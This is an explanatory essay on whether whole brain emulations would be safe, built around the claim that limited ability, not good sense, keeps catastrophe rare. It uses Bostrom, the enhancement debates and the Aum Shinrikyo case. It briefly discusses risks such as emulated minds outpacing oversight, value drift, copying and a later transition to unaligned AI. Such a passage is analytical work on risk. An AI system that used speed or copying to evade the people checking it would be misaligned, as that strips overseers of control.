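# Whole brain emulation and safety: does limited human ability keep dangerous action in check?

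## What whole brain emulation is and what the safety question asks

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the person's brain in fine detail, build a software model of it and run the model. If the copy were close enough, it would think and act as that person would over long periods. An emulation is one running copy of such a model, and "upload" is an older, more informal term for one. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, which Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls "a monumental task". According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, the necessary scanning technology and neuroscience are still missing, and perhaps the computing power is too.

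Whole brain emulation comes up in safety debates because some writers expect minds copied from people to be less dangerous than artificial minds designed from scratch. A copied mind would start out with a person's attachments, scruples and habits. How reassuring this is depends on why people so rarely cause disasters.

### How an emulation would work

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, divides emulation into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan to build a model, and running the model.

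For the scan, technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into pieces small enough for a microscope and image every piece, which would destroy the original brain. The thinnest nerve fibres can be 50 nanometres wide or less, and the consensus at the workshop was that a usable scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

Software would then trace each cell through the images, find the synapses (the junctions where one cell passes signals to another), sort the cells into types and estimate how each connection behaves. A scan shows where the parts are at a single moment, so neuroscience has to supply the rules for how each part changes over time. These include the learning rules, the processes that change brain connections over minutes to weeks and that memory and personality depend on. A model without them might hold a conversation but not remember it a week later.

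Finally, a computer would repeatedly update the state of every modelled part. It would also simulate enough of a body and its surroundings to give the brain something to see, hear and move.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, I its sensory input and O its behaviour. The brain follows some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its behaviour is O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X, rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if the same inputs lead to the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the inner workings correspond too.

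Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding, because brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which a tiny initial difference grows until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, under which the model's errors must be smaller than the noise already present in a living brain. Such an emulation would do things the original person might well have done, though not exactly what she did.

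Developers build a language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, by tuning a large network of adjustable numbers until it predicts text by many people well. They don't use a brain scan, and nothing in the procedure makes F resemble the f of any particular brain. Given enough of one woman's letters, a language model might imitate her very well, but by the definition above it would still be a simulation of her at best. Anything resembling a motive in a language model has to come from the text and later training, whereas an emulation would get its motives from the structure of the copied brain.

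An important hypothesis in the roadmap is that emulating a brain requires an inventory of its parts and the local rules for each, but little understanding of how the whole produces intelligence. This makes the project look more feasible. It also means that engineers could run a mind without being able to read its thoughts from the model.

Emulation might also succeed only in part, and Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible results. A model low on their scale would show only generic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness. A better one would show the full range of human behaviour and learning without being anyone in particular. A still better one would emulate an individual, with most of that person's memories and skills. Reproducing the motives of a particular trusted person requires at least this level. A partial brain emulation, a working model of some parts or functions of a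 brain but not a whole person, might lack the parts that restrain people. Sandberg and Bostrom leave aside whether an emulation would be conscious or would really be the person scanned. Those questions matter less for safety than how the emulation would behave.

### Four abilities a person lacks

Even a perfect copy of an ordinary person would not have all the limits of a person with a body, because it would be software. It could run faster, and its owners could copy, save, restore and edit it.

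An emulation's speed depends on its hardware. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* raises the possibility of emulations that run thousands of times faster than human brains. The speed-up is the number of hours an emulation experiences for each hour outside. At a speed-up of 1,000, an emulation would experience about eleven months during an eight-hour working day, and it would wait nearly seventeen minutes when a human colleague paused for one second before answering.

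An emulation could be copied like any other file. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that copying and speed together could turn a single emulated brain into a vast population of very fast thinkers. Emulations copied from one person form a copy group, whose members share memories and aims up to the moment of copying and then diverge. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that fast and cheap replication could once again make Darwinian evolution a powerful influence on human values, since the people most willing to multiply would come to predominate. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected similar pressures to favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups could raise the risk of human values being overridden, but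 could also help solve problems of global coordination.

Saving and restoring emulations gets less attention. Sandberg and Bostrom mention back-up copies as a way to insure the individual against death. Back-ups would also let an operator return an emulation to an earlier state after a breakdown or a quarrel, or run the same person many times from the same saved state and compare what she did. Someone who can restart from a saved copy also has less to fear from a failed attempt.

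Editing means changing the model itself. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes people who load a brain scan into a computer and then enhance the resulting processes. An editor could in principle strengthen a memory, add capacity or dampen a fear. But this would require an understanding of the brain that the builders may not have needed, so early edits could be crude. Editing can also change an emulation's wishes and judgement, which stay the same at first if it is only sped up or copied.

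### The hope of inherited motives, and a reply

In March 2010 a contributor to an online forum on rationality and artificial intelligence argued that humanity should pursue emulation as a hedge. Forum participants worried that the first very capable artificial mind might be hostile or indifferent to people, and many wanted research into "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. The contributor thought this research might be too hard to finish in time and suggested a short cut, which was to emulate some of the many fairly stable and sane minds that already exist and let them work faster. The contributor argued that these emulations would probably become more intelligent more slowly than a purpose-built machine would, which would leave more time to stop if something went wrong.

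The post compared two worlds. In one, scientists build an AI that they believe to be friendly, examine it as best they can and connect it to the internet. In the other, they emulate a thousand of the best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people. Some of the thousand may turn out to be sociopaths, but the rest can hold them in check, and the selectors are unlikely to choose mostly sociopaths by mistake. The author added that ordinary people can understand the danger of giving power to the wrong person far more easily than they can judge the design of an AI, but conceded that a cruel human mind might take more interest in making people suffer than an indifferent machine would.

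Others in the discussion gave the hope better support than the post had. They argued that centuries of experience with human behaviour would apply to emulations but not to an unfamiliar design, and that the brain's tangled organisation might slow rapid self-improvement. One participant also argued that emulation is close to all-or-nothing, because a copy that works at all will have roughly human motives, whereas the designers of a new kind of mind can get it working first and leave its motives for later.

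In the bluntest reply, a commenter wrote that people are "crazy, and uploads are no exception". On this view, human folly is why humanity faces existential risks (threats to its survival or long-term future) even without emulations. The commenter doubted that anyone could raise an emulation's intelligence step by step without changing what it cared about. Emulations might help by working quickly on the theory of safe AI, but others could work just as fast on dangerous projects unless someone managed them closely.

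People still disagree about how safe emulations would be. According to AISafety.info, a mind built from an emulation would probably be easier to align with human interests in some respects, since it may inherit human motivations. The same page warns that power has historically tended to corrupt people, and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that emulations would eventually give way to more efficient artificial minds not copied from brains. This "second transition," as Bostrom calls it, could be dangerous even if the first emulations behaved well. Neuroscientists have raised a related worry about copying whole brains. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues expect a naive replica of the human brain to reproduce human weaknesses as well as strengths, and they see difficulties even in choosing a figure like Gandhi as the template. A replica might also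 get some physical detail wrong, or have different experiences from the original and turn out differently, as identical twins do. They would rather copy selected traits, such as the capacity for cooperation.

### The limitation claim

If people are as foolish as the commenter thought, we need to explain why so few have caused a catastrophe, meaning harm to a whole society or to humanity at large. One explanation is the limitation claim, which holds that the main reason people rarely cause catastrophes is that they lack the ability, not that they are sensible or good.

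Someone can accept that limited ability is mainly what keeps dangerous action in check and still believe that most people are decent and that conscience often holds them back. But accepting the claim commits them to predicting that catastrophes would become much more common if people's abilities grew enormously while their wishes and judgement stayed the same. Emulation is a natural test case, at least as a thought experiment, because a faithful copy keeps a person's wishes and judgement but has far greater abilities.

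Four things that are easily confused might keep a person from doing catastrophic harm: having no wish to do it, good judgement, lack of ability, and other people. A man who has lost a long lawsuit against his town, for example, may be angry but have no wish to hurt anyone, in which case nothing else needs to restrain him. If he does wish it, good judgement may stop him, because he sees that he would lose his family and not win back the money. If his judgement fails, he probably lacks the skill and funds to harm a whole town, and perhaps the patience. If he has the ability, other people may still stop him, such as a friend who talks to the police or a supplier who becomes suspicious and refuses the order.

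The restraints overlap somewhat. If someone needs an accomplice and the accomplice backs out, the plan fails both because he could not act alone and because another person stopped him. Accidents also fit the scheme unevenly, since a person who means no harm can still cause it. The distinctions are useful anyway because emulation would affect each restraint differently. Wishes and judgement would carry over from the original person, at least at first. Ability would grow with speed and copying. Whether other people could intervene would depend on how quickly they noticed and whether they had fast emulations of their own.

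Good judgement overlaps with what writers on this subject call rationality, which means choosing means that serve one's ends, whatever those ends are. A swindler who patiently studies his victims for a year is rational in this sense, though he isn't kind. A loving grandmother who treats a child's pneumonia with herbal tea has chosen a poor means of helping. The commenter's word "crazy" is mostly a complaint about rationality, because people want humanity to survive but take risks that they would reject if they thought them through. More rationality would help such people, but it would also make the swindler more harmful.

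### Three risks

Emulation could go wrong through misuse, mental instability or runaway enhancement.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an emulation's abilities to do harm, either by the emulation itself or by whoever controls the computer it runs on. A human example is a bookkeeper of sound mind who secretly uses the passwords to her employer's accounts to pay herself.

Mental instability is a breakdown in the emulated person's thinking or mood that stops him from behaving as the original would in good health. An imperfect copy, isolation, or living at a different speed might cause it. A new parent who flies into a rage over a dropped spoon after weeks of broken sleep shows a mild form of it. He intends no harm and would be ashamed once rested.

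Runaway enhancement is a series of improvements to a mind in which each one makes the next easier, until the changes come faster than anyone can check them. It can bring value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about, caused by experience, editing or competition. For example, an office worker might take a stimulant to meet a deadline. It works, so he takes on more projects and raises the dose to keep up. Each increase seems reasonable to him, but he decides on it in a state of mind that the previous dose has already altered.

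## The argument that inability, not good sense, prevents catastrophe

Supporters of the limitation claim can defend it in four steps. First, people are bad at choosing means to their ends, so good sense is probably not what prevents disaster. Second, in any large population, a few people would cause a catastrophe if they could. Third, improving technology keeps reducing the skill and resources they would need. Fourth, neither the police nor the fear of punishment will stop all of these people. If each step holds, catastrophes have been rare mainly because the people who wanted them could not cause them.

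### The four steps

The evidence that people plan badly comes mostly from everyday life. In *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010), Anna Salamon asked why people so often pursue their goals in ineffective ways when they could find better ones by trying. Many go through long training to earn more without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. Others type with two fingers for hours a day and never try a typing course. Salamon compared them to an eight-year-old failing a calculus test, who fails because most possible answers are wrong and she has no way to find the right ones. Similarly, most actions do little for any given goal, and people don't automatically ask what they are trying to achieve, find out how others have achieved it, or test several methods.

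The essay relies on examples and introspection, not measurements, but the poor planning it describes is familiar. People with destructive goals plan poorly too. The embittered man who lost his lawsuit may spend his evenings writing threats instead of finding out what would really hurt the town. Poor planning is therefore partly a kind of inability.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) relies heavily on the assumption that some people would destroy a great deal if they could. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, and Bostrom thinks this is because we have "just been lucky", not because of careful technology policy.

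His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A single person still could not have destroyed civilisation, since bombing hundreds of cities without getting caught would be very hard. But hundreds of people might each have destroyed one city, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. The "apocalyptic residual" is Bostrom's name for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He judges it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion.

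Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, has a joke called "Moore's Law of Mad Science", after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. As Salamon retells it in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Suppose the minimum starts at 160, which about one person in 30,000 exceeds. In a population of 8 billion, about 250,000 people would meet it. After 22.5 years the minimum would be 145, and nearly 11 million people would meet it. After another 22.5 years it would be 130, and about 180 million would meet it.

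The joke doesn't describe a measured trend, and the requirement may not fall steadily. Intelligence is also only one part of ability, because someone who fully understands how a bomb works still needs to obtain plutonium. But the philosophers Persson and Savulescu defended a serious version of the idea in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), having first published it in 2008. They were writing about cognitive enhancement, which means improving memory, attention or reasoning through drugs, genetic changes or other means. They argued that scientific progress lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people, that a huge population is bound to include some people who want to, and that cognitive enhancement would bring the danger closer by speeding up science. A few states acquired the power to destroy the world in the middle of the last century, and Persson and Savulescu expected many more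 people, "perhaps millions", to acquire it in this one.

The last step of the argument is that nobody can reliably stop them all. Bostrom describes the present world as a "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably intercept everyone who prepares a serious crime, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. Punishment doesn't deter someone willing to lose both his life and his liberty. Bostrom thinks deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology even if every perpetrator were certain to be caught.

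Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It concerns what would happen if destruction became easy, whereas the limitation claim concerns why catastrophes are rare now. Someone could believe that a black ball would be fatal and still think that decency is the main reason catastrophes are rare now.

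### A simple model

A small model shows how the restraints combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates:

catastrophes a year = people × share who wish it × share of those able × share not stopped

The share who wish it is the proportion of people who would attempt a catastrophe in a given year if they could, which excludes anyone whom conscience or good judgement holds back. The share of those able is the proportion of this group who have the skill, money and materials they need. The share not stopped is the proportion of those able people whom others fail to stop.

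Suppose there are 8 billion people and 1 in 10 million wishes for a catastrophe, which makes 800 ill-wishers. If 1 in 10,000 of them is able to cause one, the average number of able ill-wishers is 0.08. If others fail to stop 1 in 10 of those each year, the result is 0.008 catastrophes a year, or one every 125 years. If a new technology then makes ability a hundred times more common, so that 1 ill-wisher in 100 is able, the rate rises to 0.8 a year, or four catastrophes every five years, even though people are no crueller or more foolish than before.

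But the rate could also be 0.008 in a world where only 1 person in 10 billion wishes for a catastrophe, which makes an average of 0.8 ill-wishers in the whole population. In this world, 1 in 10 ill-wishers is able to cause one, and 1 in 10 of those is not stopped. Ability can then rise at most tenfold, because at that point every ill-wisher is able. The rate would rise to 0.08, or one catastrophe every twelve and a half years. That would still be bad, but it is a tenth of the rate that the hundredfold rise produced in the first world.

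The same low rate can also come from vigilant institutions:

| Main restraint | Share who wish it | Share of those able | Share not stopped | Catastrophes a year | If all ill-wishers were able | If nobody were stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.008 | 80 | 0.08 |
| Lack of the wish | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
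| Other people | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.08 | 80 |

The limitation claim is, in effect, that the real world resembles the top row, where universal ability would be a thousand times as dangerous as in either of the other two rows.

The model treats the shares as separate, although they may affect one another. Gaining power might change what a person wants, for example. The model also counts only deliberate harm, not accidents. Bostrom recounts that American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons for a thermonuclear test in 1954. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists were highly capable, but their good sense failed on a single point, and adding more people like them would not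 obviously make such errors rarer.

### What a calm record can show

All three rows of the table give a rate of 0.008 catastrophes a year, so the chance of getting through eighty years without one is about 53 per cent, whichever restraint is responsible. A long calm is evidence that the product of the shares is small, and it can rule out very high rates. But it cannot by itself show which of the shares is small, so the rarity of catastrophes is not proof of either human decency or human weakness.

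Arguments from survival also face the difficulty that people can never find a catastrophe that killed everyone in their own past, because nobody would be left to discover it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic shadow*, applied this problem to the study of human extinction. An insurer who judged a shipping route by interviewing the sailors who came home would have a similar problem, because all of them would have survived, however dangerous the route was.

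*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) rejects the claim that estimates drawn from the historical record are biased because only survivors can make them. An example shows how the bias might not arise. Suppose there are 100 safe worlds, where the chance of extinction over a century is 1 in 100, and 100 dangerous worlds, where it is 1 in 2. After a century, people are still alive in about 99 of the safe worlds and 50 of the dangerous ones. Every surviving world has a history without extinction, so the record can seem useless for telling safe worlds from dangerous ones. But about two-thirds of the surviving worlds are safe, compared with half of the worlds at the start, so a survivor who reasons from these odds should become more confident that her world is safe. Whether she may treat her own existence as evidence in this way is disputed.

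Survivorship bias has a limited effect on the evidence that inability prevents catastrophe, because most catastrophes would leave witnesses. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half the world's economic output for over a decade. If an attack killed 15 per cent of humanity, the other 85 per cent would know about it. The absence of such attacks from the record is therefore ordinary evidence, and the bias arises only for total extinction, which would leave no one to observe it. Even an unbiased estimate would only give the overall rate of catastrophe.

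Better evidence would come from people who already have the ability to do great harm. If they almost never use it, either few of them want to or something else restrains them. Persson and Savulescu supply a small-scale example when they note, to show how easy killing is, that most of their readers have access to a car and could kill several people by driving into a crowd. Millions of people have this ability every day, and hardly any of them use it. A person who would not run down pedestrians is unlikely to want to destroy a civilisation. But the example doesn't settle how many people would want to, and in so large a population even a tiny share may be too many.

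### Defenders gain ability too

A technology that makes attackers more capable may also help everyone who tries to stop them. In the model, a hundredfold rise in ability adds no harm if the share of attackers not stopped falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. So the limitation claim implies danger only if protection improves more slowly than attackers' ability.

Persson and Savulescu argued that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent. In 2007 a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech, an American university, most of them within minutes. Persson and Savulescu remarked that hardly anyone ever has the chance to save 32 lives so quickly. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, called this remark "manifestly absurd". Someone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save more than 32 people in minutes. In December 2009 a passenger and the cabin crew overpowered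 a man trying to detonate a bomb on an airliner carrying 290 people. Vaccination eradicated smallpox, which by one estimate killed 300 to 500 million people, and it still saves lives every year. Harris expected that cognitively enhanced scientists might also produce a vaccine against an engineered disease in time.

Persson and Savulescu replied that they had never denied that people can save many lives. But a rescuer needs an emergency and has to be in the right place, while a driver near a crowd can kill people without either condition. The smallpox programme took ten years and had to reach every country, and they argued that someone who deliberately released the virus could cause as many deaths much sooner. They compared a life to a house of cards, which falls when someone removes almost any card. Defenders have to guard all the conditions that keep people alive because an attacker can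 choose which to remove.

The point about choice is their strongest. If defenders stop 99 per cent of attempts, they have only about a 37 per cent chance of stopping all of a hundred attempts, so attackers who need only one success have a large advantage. The rest of their reply matters less here. They argued that a killer is responsible for the loss of a victim's whole future, while a rescuer can't take credit for the whole future of the person saved, because many other conditions also make that future possible. This may be right about moral responsibility, but it doesn't tell us how often rescuers succeed. Harris's examples show that this varies by threat. A vaccine can permanently remove one disease as a weapon, but a city has no comparable protection against a nuclear bomb.

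Salamon gives a reason to think that emulation in particular could favour the defenders. A project four years ahead of its rivals, running emulations 1,000 times faster than biological brains, would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety. She also suggests that Moore's Law of Mad Science would stop for emulations. Faster computers would speed up AI programs, but they would also speed up the emulations watching those programs, so the programs would seem no faster to them. Both advantages depend on the careful side having emulations. If a reckless group also has them, its members gain the same extra time. People with biological brains gain none, and the law may continue to hold for them.

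### What able people have to lose

The people who could do the most damage tend to have skills, salaries, colleagues and families, which may be why so few of them do any. On this view, many people are able to do serious harm and some people want to, but few are in both groups. Multiplying the share who are able by the share who want to, as if the two were unrelated, therefore greatly exaggerates the danger.

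The model can account for this because it uses the proportion of ill-wishers who are able, not the proportion of people in general. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is able but only 1 ill-wisher in a million is. With the other numbers from the top row, the rate falls from 0.008 to 0.00008 a year. This lower rate depends on ability coming only with a career. If a tool makes 1 person in 100 able regardless of character, 1 ill-wisher in 100 also becomes able, and the rate rises to 0.8 a year. The rate rises more when ability becomes available to everyone if present arrangements are better at keeping it from ill-wishers.

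Years of training filter out some dangerous people, because teachers and colleagues have time to notice them and an angry person has time to calm down. Bostrom allows that screening people who work in certain laboratories could help for the first few years after a dangerous discovery, while only specialists can use it. After that, he expects the discovery to spread. An emulation's owners could avoid the scrutiny that comes with training by giving the emulated person a hundred years of subjective study without the acquaintances who would ordinarily have watched her change. Back-ups would also leave the emulation with less to lose.

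### Whether clearer thinking makes people better

Harris is more hopeful about ability. He thinks much immorality depends on mistakes. A person who hates a racial group usually believes false things about its members or generalises carelessly from a few of them, and education can correct both errors. Harris credits education, knowledge, public disapproval and legislation with a large reduction in racism over the past century. On this view, cognitive enhancement would be a form of moral enhancement, the improvement of people's motives or conduct. It might also reduce the danger from incompetence. Harris follows the astronomer Martin Rees in considering that danger at least as serious as the danger from malice.

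Persson and Savulescu agreed that education can weaken racism but doubted that it is enough. They held that a good person must know what is right and also want it strongly enough to overcome selfishness and hostility to outsiders. They cited the mass violence in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s as evidence that hidden hostility can return quickly, and argued that morals have improved much less than technology since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. They wanted research into biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, but admitted that these might come too late. Harris himself had conceded that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Salamon's essay also supports them. She observes that the parts of the mind that reason in words only weakly influence the parts that drive behaviour, so that knowing ice cream is unhealthy doesn't make her stop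 wanting it.

Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objected that the scientific progress Persson and Savulescu feared could also make dramatic moral improvement possible. *The current debate*, a later article, defends them against most of her criticisms but finds that they left this one unanswered. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, extend the objection, arguing that holding back cognitive enhancement would also threaten the development of moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu had already denied, in their answer to Harris, that they wanted to hold back cognitive enhancement. They said that accelerated progress was worse in one respect, but that research should continue, with some of it directed at improving morals.

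Hardly any of this is about the very small group that the limitation claim depends on. Education may have made ordinary people less racist without changing the mind of someone who would gladly see civilisation end. In the model, the share of people who want a catastrophe would have to fall by a factor of a hundred to offset a hundredfold rise in ability, and neither side offers evidence that better thinking has so large an effect.

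Bostrom is more pessimistic still, estimating that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from an easily used weapon of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent. A rough calculation reproduces these figures. Devastation here means killing 15 per cent of 8 billion people, or 1.2 billion. If a new weapon let each user kill a million people, that would take 1,200 users, but if each could kill a billion, two would be enough. Reducing the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 prevents devastation only if the number of users required lies between 4,000 and 8,000. Nobody knows this number even to the nearest factor of ten. If the uncertainty covers between three and six factors of ten, and every factor of ten is equally likely, the chance that the number lies in that gap is between 10 and 5 per cent. In the simple model, halving the ill-wishers halves the number of catastrophes, because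 the model counts attacks one by one, while Bostrom asks whether all of them together would bring civilisation down.

### Institutions

The limitation claim may also attribute to weakness some of the restraint that institutions provide. Pilots, doctors and chefs could kill many people, but Persson and Savulescu observe that laws and security measures prevent or discourage them from doing so. They also cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's calculation that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, not 100 million, if they had been as deadly in proportion to population as the wars of a typical tribal society. A person's chance of dying in war was therefore about twenty times lower, even though weapons had become vastly more powerful. If inability were the only important restraint, that chance should have risen. Persson and Savulescu reply that a single outbreak of violence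 can now do far more damage, so the risk of the worst case can grow even as the average chance of dying in war falls.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for the limitation claim. According to Bostrom, the United States and the Soviet Union had 70,000 nuclear warheads between them in 1986, more than enough to devastate civilisation, and neither used one in war during the Cold War. Their leaders had the ability, but fear of retaliation restrained them, perhaps with help from good judgement, and some historians would add a good deal of luck. For private individuals, the effects of weakness and institutions are hard to separate. Nobody outside a government is known ever to have had a nuclear weapon, partly because the materials are hard to make and partly because of treaties and other efforts to stop their spread. A would-be bomber who can't get plutonium is unable to act partly because other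 people keep it from him.

This matters for emulation because speed and copying increase some abilities more than others. An emulation could learn physics in an afternoon but would still need plutonium, so controls on materials would keep working for a while. Controls that depend on noticing a plot in time are more vulnerable. Bostrom writes that preventive policing depends on how long an attack takes to prepare and how visible the preparations are. One of his examples is a weapon that five moderately skilled people could build in a year. At a speed-up of 1,000, five emulations would complete a year of planning inside a computer in under nine hours. Only the physical work would still happen at a pace the police could match.

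## Cases, crime statistics and trials: what stops people who want to do great harm

A long period without large-scale harm doesn't show which restraint prevented it. People who have tried to kill on a large scale are more informative, because they clearly wanted to do harm. If they failed, something other than a lack of malice stopped them. Such people are rare, so researchers also study crime registers, run trials with harmless volunteers and read reports from companies whose products criminals have misused.

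### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme discovered so far, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues studied the programme by interviewing and corresponding with former leaders, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the study. Bleek, who worked on its early stages, thinks nobody had questioned these leaders in detail about biological weapons before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had caused casualties.

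The cult began as a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, two dozen Japanese properties and several foreign offices. A US Senate subcommittee put its total resources in 1995 at more than $1 billion, while a glossary that accompanies Bleek's article gives $300 million to $1 billion. On either estimate, the cult could afford the millions of dollars it spent on weapons.

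The cult's wish to do harm grew over several years. In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help to avert. He later taught that it was inevitable and that only members would survive, and finally that the cult should bring it about. The cult's crimes also became more serious. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned in secret. Members then killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. In 1990 the cult spent millions on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Asahara then ordered work on weapons of mass destruction.

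Bleek concludes that moral inhibitions seem to have done little to restrain the group. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, and each crime made it harder for them to leave because it gave the police another reason to arrest them. The ordinary members who staffed the weapons facilities often didn't know what they were helping to make. It is unclear whether they would have refused if they had known, and Asahara didn't try to find out.

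Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax bacteria, mostly in and around Tokyo. No one is known to have fallen ill. Several members accidentally exposed themselves without effect, and one man fell into a production tank and nearly drowned but did not get sick. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful organism. Even with one, it would have struggled to grow it, protect its own members and infect anyone else.

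The head of the biological programme had studied virology to doctoral level but was not an expert on bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the study came out, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Specialists call this tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. The cult had failed despite its wealth and dedicated staff, and Rosenau had already concluded from this in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people had claimed.

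The cult's chemical weapons did kill people. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) gives a toll of 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, while the glossary with Bleek's article gives 12 dead and 1,039 injured. The injury counts may differ so widely because the sources treat people with slight symptoms differently. Including an earlier attack in the city of Matsumoto, the cult's sarin killed 20 people in total. That is far short of an apocalypse, and fewer than the 32 people a lone gunman killed at Virginia Tech.

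Skill, secrecy and group dynamics all contributed to this result. The cult avoided suppliers who might have led the police to it, and this made its lack of skill matter more. In 1990 the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, although the police did not know about them. Danzig's team called the police effort "remarkably lax". In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building, and officers collected samples that nobody tested until after the Tokyo attack. Other people therefore restrained the cult partly because it feared them more than it needed to.

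Group dynamics both helped and hindered the cult. Loyalty to Asahara kept the inner circle trying despite repeated failures, and the small number of participants helped keep the work secret. But senior members exaggerated their projects' progress to please him, and he changed direction on a whim. The cult spread material that had shown no clear effect in tests on mice. It also sent members to search Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes.

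The cult's two weapons programmes had the same leader, drew on the same money and had to hide from the same police, but only the chemical programme killed anybody. So secrecy and flattery can't fully explain why the biological one failed. The clearest difference is that the biological work depended more on practised skill, which the cult lacked. This supports the limitation claim, at least for one kind of weapon.

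The case also shows that poor judgement can protect other people. Bleek attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be less inept. A more rational Aum would have been more dangerous, because it would have tested its products properly and dropped the earthquake machine.

Much of the evidence on Aum comes from former members' memories of events some twenty years earlier, and the head of the biological programme declined to be interviewed. Aum was also a very strange organisation, and Bleek advises caution about generalising from it.

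### Other attempts since 1990

After the Tokyo attack, fear of terrorism with weapons of mass destruction spread in the United States. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such a weapon within five or ten years. The following decades were much less deadly than predicted.

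*Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) summarises a University of Maryland database of 593 events from 1990 to 2024 in which groups or individuals outside government pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most had ideological motives. Of the 593 events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. These killed at least 546 people, an average of about two known deaths per attack, and injured at least 5,845. Only 65 attacks are known to have killed anyone. The real figures are probably higher, because researchers could not establish the number of deaths in 28 attacks or the number of injuries in 38.

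More than four-fifths of the attacks involved chemicals, and only 28 involved biological agents. Every recorded biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin, which is a poison made by a living thing. Unlike an infection, a toxin cannot spread from person to person. Ideologically motivated events have generally become less frequent since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Binder concludes that the people behind them "generally lack significant chemical or biological skills or experience". The rare sophisticated biological cases were crimes involving insiders.

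These figures fit the limitation claim, but other restraints could also explain many of them. The remaining 309 events never became attacks, including plots that the authorities broke up and others that the plotters abandoned. Plotters may give up for reasons such as technical failure, fear or second thoughts. Binder suggests that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do, and recommends detailed case studies.

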